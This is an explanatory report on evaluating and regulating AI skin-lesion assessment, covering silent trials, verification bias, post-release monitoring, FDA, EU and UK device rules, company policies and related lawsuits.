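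In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) describe a classifier that used ultrasound images to predict whether a baby's swollen kidney would need surgery. Its AUC was 0.90 on held-out images. When they ran it silently on 523 kidneys from new patients, its AUC was 0.50 and it flagged every kidney.

The model performed poorly on the new images mainly because they were PNG files, while the training images were JPEGs. After the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUC rose to 0.84 without retraining. The researchers had suspected a change in the patients. The new babies were younger, averaging 35 weeks instead of 61, and the balance between left and right kidneys was different. But giving the model each baby's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51.

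The threshold still didn't transfer, since specificity was 26%, down from 69% in the original test. The researchers then added the new cases to the training data and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys, in which the AUC was 0.92 and specificity was 52%.

A random held-out sample could not have exposed this fault, because its files had the same format as the training images. A skin app could fail in the same way if a phone maker changed its default photo format. A silent trial can also show which diseases users photograph, how they word their questions and how many uploads are too poor in quality to assess.

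If a product is already in use, developers can test a new version by running it on users' uploads, with their consent, while showing them only the current version's answers. Before a first release, dermatologists could answer the users, and their diagnoses could be compared with the model's.

An app's sensitivity can look far too high when few of the people it clears are checked for cancer. Suppose 100 users have cancer and the app's current version flags 80 of them. Doctors biopsy 70 of those 80, but only 2 of the 20 the app cleared, because the other 18 don't see a doctor. The app caught 70 of the 72 confirmed cancers, so its sensitivity appears to be 97% instead of 80%. To find the missing cancers, the developer has to follow up a random sample of people the app cleared.

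Published silent trials often omit this kind of check. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* examined 75 articles published from 2015 to 2025. Most reported AUC and similar scores, but far fewer compared the system's outputs with clinicians' findings in the same setting. There are no formal guidelines for running such trials. Of 1,357 AI medical devices authorised in the US, only 2.5% were linked to a registered prospective trial of any kind, according to HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026).

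### Monitoring after release

Performance can change after release because phones, users and diseases change, or because the company updates the model. Testers can tell these causes apart by running the same private set of photos through the product every day. If the answers change by more than their usual variation, the system has changed. If they stay the same while results for users get worse, the uploads have probably changed.

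The developer can track some warning signs without knowing the diagnoses, such as changes in the brightness and sharpness of uploads, the mix of phones, and the share of cases that the assistant declines or refers. If the assistant normally declines 10% of 1,000 uploads a week, chance alone will rarely push that above 13%. A higher figure is a reason to investigate, though it doesn't prove that accuracy has fallen. Accuracy can also fall without any of these signs. If a new infection looks exactly like eczema, the photos will seem normal while more of the answers are wrong.

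To find silent failures, the developer needs to regularly sample cases with reliable diagnoses. An 80% chance of noticing that the silent failure rate has doubled from 2% to 4% requires about 480 graded cases, which takes nearly five weeks at 100 cases a week.

Monitoring after release can eventually gather the number of cases that a test before release lacks. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (2023) reports how DERM, the Skin Analytics classifier, performed in the skin cancer services of two British hospitals from July 2021 to October 2022. A later poster by the company's staff, *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, gives sensitivities of 94.6% to 98.1% for different kinds of lesion, with confidence intervals less than two percentage points wide. The interval around the 94.6% figure implies a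 sample of about 2,700 lesions. DERM is used within a clinical service that can arrange biopsies, whereas a consumer assistant usually receives no diagnosis to check its answer against.

Monitoring can also show how people act on the answers, which a silent trial can't do because users never see them. A developer could ask a random sample of users three months later whether they saw a doctor and what the diagnosis was. If many people who were told to have a mole examined never went, the assistant's measured sensitivity would overstate how many cancers it helps to find.

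## Legal duties and company practice

The makers of a skin-cancer app and a general assistant can have different legal duties even when both products give the same answer about the same mole, because regulators in the US, the EU and the UK classify software mainly by its maker's intended use. A company can sell an assistant without calling it a diagnostic tool. The US adopted detailed testing rules for skin-cancer software in March 2026, but they apply to tools for dermatologists, not consumer apps.

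### How intended use decides

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Congress exempted some decision-support software in 2016, but only if it supports health professionals and doesn't analyse medical images. According to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), medical images include dermatology pictures, and also pictures taken for other reasons if software analyses them for a medical purpose. A holiday photo therefore counts as a medical image if an app checks a mole in it for cancer.

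An app marketed for checking moles for melanoma has a diagnostic purpose, so it is a medical device. A general assistant may analyse the same photo, but its maker sells it for writing, coding and many other tasks. OpenAI says its health product is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Such a statement supports the company's case that its product is not a device, but doesn't settle the question, because US regulations let the FDA infer a product's purpose from its design and distribution as well as from the company's statements.

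Under *General Wellness* (2026), the FDA leaves alone low-risk products that encourage a healthy lifestyle. A product loses this treatment if its advertising, interface or functions refer to specific diseases, or if its maker says it is for diagnosis or screening. A skin checker sold as a wellness product with the slogan "know your skin" would therefore lose it if the app's replies said "possible melanoma". Products that qualify have not had to show the FDA that they work.

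### Rules for dermatologists' tools

FDA's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (2026) moved tools that help trained physicians judge suspicious lesions from the highest-risk class of device to the middle one. Makers can now seek clearance by showing that a product is equivalent to one already on the market. In return, they must meet conditions that address several kinds of distribution shift:

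- They must test a representative range of skin types, ages and body sites, and analyse the results by subgroup.
- They must test the software with the specific hardware that captures the images, and say which hardware is compatible.
- They must show that results are repeatable across operators and "challenging use conditions". The rule has no separate test for blurred or dark pictures.
- The software alone must catch at least 90% of the lesions most likely to spread, unless the maker can justify a lower figure. Physicians must also be more accurate with it than without it.
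- The label must report performance for each relevant subgroup and name any group for which the device may work less well.

The 90% minimum doesn't apply to each subgroup separately. Suppose a test includes 280 melanomas on light skin and 20 on dark skin. A device that catches 260 of the first group and 10 of the second meets the minimum, although it misses half of the melanomas on dark skin. The manufacturer would have to disclose this on the label, and the FDA might refuse clearance because of it.

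The rule also doesn't specify whether the 90% minimum applies to the measured sensitivity or, as one public comment had proposed, to the lower end of its confidence interval. In a test with 300 melanomas, a device would have to detect 270 under the first interpretation and 281 under the second.

Most members of the FDA's advisory panel thought the agency needed more information before writing such rules. The FDA relied largely on its experience with two devices, MelaFind and Nevisense, neither of which uses ordinary photographs. MelaFind captures images at several wavelengths of light, and Nevisense measures the skin's electrical resistance. Both also have fixed algorithms, and the FDA expects software that keeps changing as it analyzes new lesions to raise different safety questions.

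Consumer apps can't use this route because the order covers prescription devices for physicians who have already found a suspicious lesion, and it excludes general screening. The FDA agreed with critics that untrained users would face different risks, and its panel had advised higher accuracy thresholds for stand-alone devices than for those that assist a doctor. A consumer app would therefore need its own authorisation, supported by evidence from people like its users.

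### What the FDA may ask of generative AI

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on medical devices that use generative AI, the kind of model behind general assistants. The agency's page for the paper states that it is not guidance and proposes no change in policy. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), an alert from the law firm Covington, notes that the paper also leaves open which functions count as devices. It is therefore unsettled whether an assistant that comments on skin photos counts as one.

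For functions that do count, the paper suggests judging risk by how strongly the software directs action and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low. A question about a changing mole would presumably rank much higher, because a wrong answer could delay cancer treatment. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an analysis by a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, highlights that patient-facing functions may rank higher because patients can't check the answers. It also highlights that adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make a directive answer less directive.

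The paper also suggests testing these devices somewhat like doctors, first with standard exams and then in realistic use. Innolitics's summary lists ten areas for the exams. Several directly concern silent failure, including false confidence, excessive reassurance and failure to defer to a clinician. Testers would also penalise devices that refuse too often or send everyone to the emergency department. Other areas cover repeated runs and performance in different groups of people. The summary's examples are mostly about language, such as paraphrased questions, dialects and accents, and don't mention cameras, lighting or skin tone.

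Regulators have little experience with generative AI devices. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* counts about 1,450 authorised AI devices and finds that none appears to use generative AI. Innolitics disagrees, citing UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. Innolitics describes UpDoc as a conversational front end to a fixed medical protocol, supervised by a clinician. That design may explain the different counts. UpDoc is much narrower than an assistant that accepts any photo and any question.

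### The EU and the UK

EU law also classifies medical software by its intended purpose. Software that informs a diagnosis needs approval from an outside body before sale, and it falls in the highest class if a wrong decision could cause death. Skin Analytics holds a certificate in that class for DERM. The EU's device regulation requires makers of mobile software to account for the phone's features and for varying light where people use it. This general design duty does not require tests with particular cameras. Skin tone also falls under a general duty, which is to have evidence that covers the product's intended patients.

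The EU's AI Act will add requirements for representative data, accuracy and robustness, but later than first planned. According to a European Parliament summary, they will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, including medical devices. Stand-alone high-risk systems have until 2 December 2027. The amendments that delayed the requirements are already in force, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), and also widen the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. That could make it easier to test by skin tone, which may involve processing data that reveals ethnic origin.

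Makers of medical AI will probably have to follow both the AI Act and medical device law. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Provisional Deal Announced* notes that machinery received an exemption from direct application of the AI Act, but medical devices did not. The European Commission can limit overlapping requirements. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* says the EU's AI Office will supervise systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model. ChatGPT and Gemini fit that description, but that does not make them medical devices.

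In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) applies the same basic test. Its *Impact of AI on the regulation of medical products* explains that a product is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. The NHS's *Writing an intended purpose statement for software medical devices* tells developers to state what the software does, who will use it, on which patients and where. It warns that the MHRA interprets these statements as broadly as possible. A company that declares home use by the public should therefore expect to test in homes. In 2024 the government said that the MHRA was asking applicants to explain how they would address bias, which is broader than asking for a test by skin type.

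The MHRA has been stricter about disclaimers, at least for one kind of product. Its July 2026 guidance, *Ambient voice technology enabled products*, covers software that turns conversations into medical notes, often with a general-purpose language model. According to Bristows' *New MHRA guidance on regulation of ambient voice technology AI scribes*, the agency considers "not for diagnosis" an inadequate safeguard when better design could reduce the risk, and it expects makers to plan for foreseeable misuse. If the MHRA applied this reasoning to skin photos, a company would find it hard to rely on a disclaimer while its assistant named diseases from blurred pictures. However, the guidance doesn't cover general assistants, and these duties apply only to products that count as medical devices.

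### What companies publish

AI assistant makers' usage policies put much of the responsibility on their customers. OpenAI's October 2025 policy prohibits using its services for tailored medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, businesses that use Claude to give consumers medical guidance must have a qualified professional review it. Neither rule requires the company's own chat app to decline a question about a mole.

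Health benchmarks provide some evidence about the models, but less about how they handle photos. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, scores replies to 5,000 text conversations against criteria written by doctors. Some of the conversations test whether a model asks for missing information and responds sensibly to uncertainty. Both skills would help an assistant that receives a blurry photo, but a text conversation can't show whether it would notice the blur. Google's model card for MedGemma includes a dermatology score based on multiple-choice questions about images. That score doesn't show how often the model would decline to answer if it could.

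In its discussion paper, the FDA suggests that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information about a model, which medical device makers could then cite in their own applications. According to Innolitics, the FDA would like these files to include results by subgroup, known failures in healthcare and a commitment to give notice of updates. The FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" such things. Because the files would be confidential, users and outside researchers would still have to run their own tests.

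### Enforcement and lawsuits

Advertising law can apply to a skin app whether or not the app is a medical device. In 2015 the US Federal Trade Commission, which acts against deceptive marketing, brought cases against marketers of two phone apps, MelApp and Mole Detective. The apps used a photo of a mole to rate its melanoma risk as low, medium or high. The commission alleged that the marketers lacked adequate evidence for their claims. Settlements barred them from claiming that an app could detect melanoma unless human clinical testing supported the claim.

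That approach works best against a company that advertises accuracy. If a company makes no claims about its assistant's ability to assess moles, there may be no false claim to challenge, even if the assistant often comments on them. Medical device law has a similar weakness because it also depends heavily on what a company says about its product.

Injured users can sue without waiting for a regulator. Tanatarova describes three cases against OpenAI from 2026 and mentions no medical images in any of them. In July, a Florida man alleged that ChatGPT had discouraged him from getting treatment before a blood clot in his lungs nearly killed him. In October, the family of a Seattle woman who died from epilepsy after tapering off her medication sued over the advice she received. Iowa's attorney general sued the same month, alleging that the company had deceived the public about its chatbot's effects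 on children.

In a case about a skin photo, the company could argue that the picture was too poor for any dermatologist to recognise the cancer. The user could reply that the assistant should then have asked for a better photo. A court would have to decide whether a wrong diagnosis or a missing warning caused the harm, and the saved photo and reply would be important evidence for both sides.

Liability for such errors is also disputed. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers have asked the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the makers are best placed to evaluate them. A November 2026 draft bill in Utah would define when developers, doctors or healthcare organisations are liable for harm from AI errors.

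### Stricter rules or faster ones?

The best argument for stricter rules is how poorly products already on sale perform. Anyone could download the ten skin cancer apps in the December 2026 study, but none met both accuracy targets, and one missed every melanoma. A rule now requires 90% sensitivity and results by skin type for tools that dermatologists use. Dermatologists can overrule a wrong answer, but people at home can't recognise most errors, so they need such a rule more.

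Opponents argue that strict rules can also harm people. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber represents companies that would bear the cost, but the concern about access is reasonable. If a rule led assistants to refuse all skin photos, many users would turn to web searches, which served people poorly in the Reddit test.

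A more practical objection is that regulators and studies are too slow to keep up with the products. After its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, the FDA took two years to publish an action plan and several more to issue the main guidance, according to Covington. Companies replace their assistants within months, so a year-long study could lead to approval of a model that nobody uses any more.

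Regulators can partly address this by approving some changes in advance. A US device maker can submit a *predetermined change control plan*, which lists future modifications and how the maker will test them. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) gives examples that would suit a skin app, such as accepting new kinds of input or improving performance for a particular group. However, the modifications must be specific and limited, and replacing the language model behind an assistant could alter thousands of behaviours at once. A change outside the plan needs a new submission. The UK is also looking for faster methods. *Exploring the future of Medical Device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock* (Templeman-Coleman, 2026) describes how a team from the English health service tried out new regulatory ideas on a language-model tool.

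The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy with a commercial interest in the question, favours this. It argues that a study before release tests only one version of a model, while monitoring can catch failures that no one predicted. The argument does fit the evidence from silent trials, where a change of file format ruined the performance of a model that had tested well.

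Monitoring finds errors only after they have reached users. Suppose people send an assistant a million photos of lesions a month, 1% of them malignant. If an update lowers the assistant's sensitivity from 90% to 80%, it will miss 1,000 more cancers every month until someone notices. That could take a long time, because the company rarely learns the true diagnosis.
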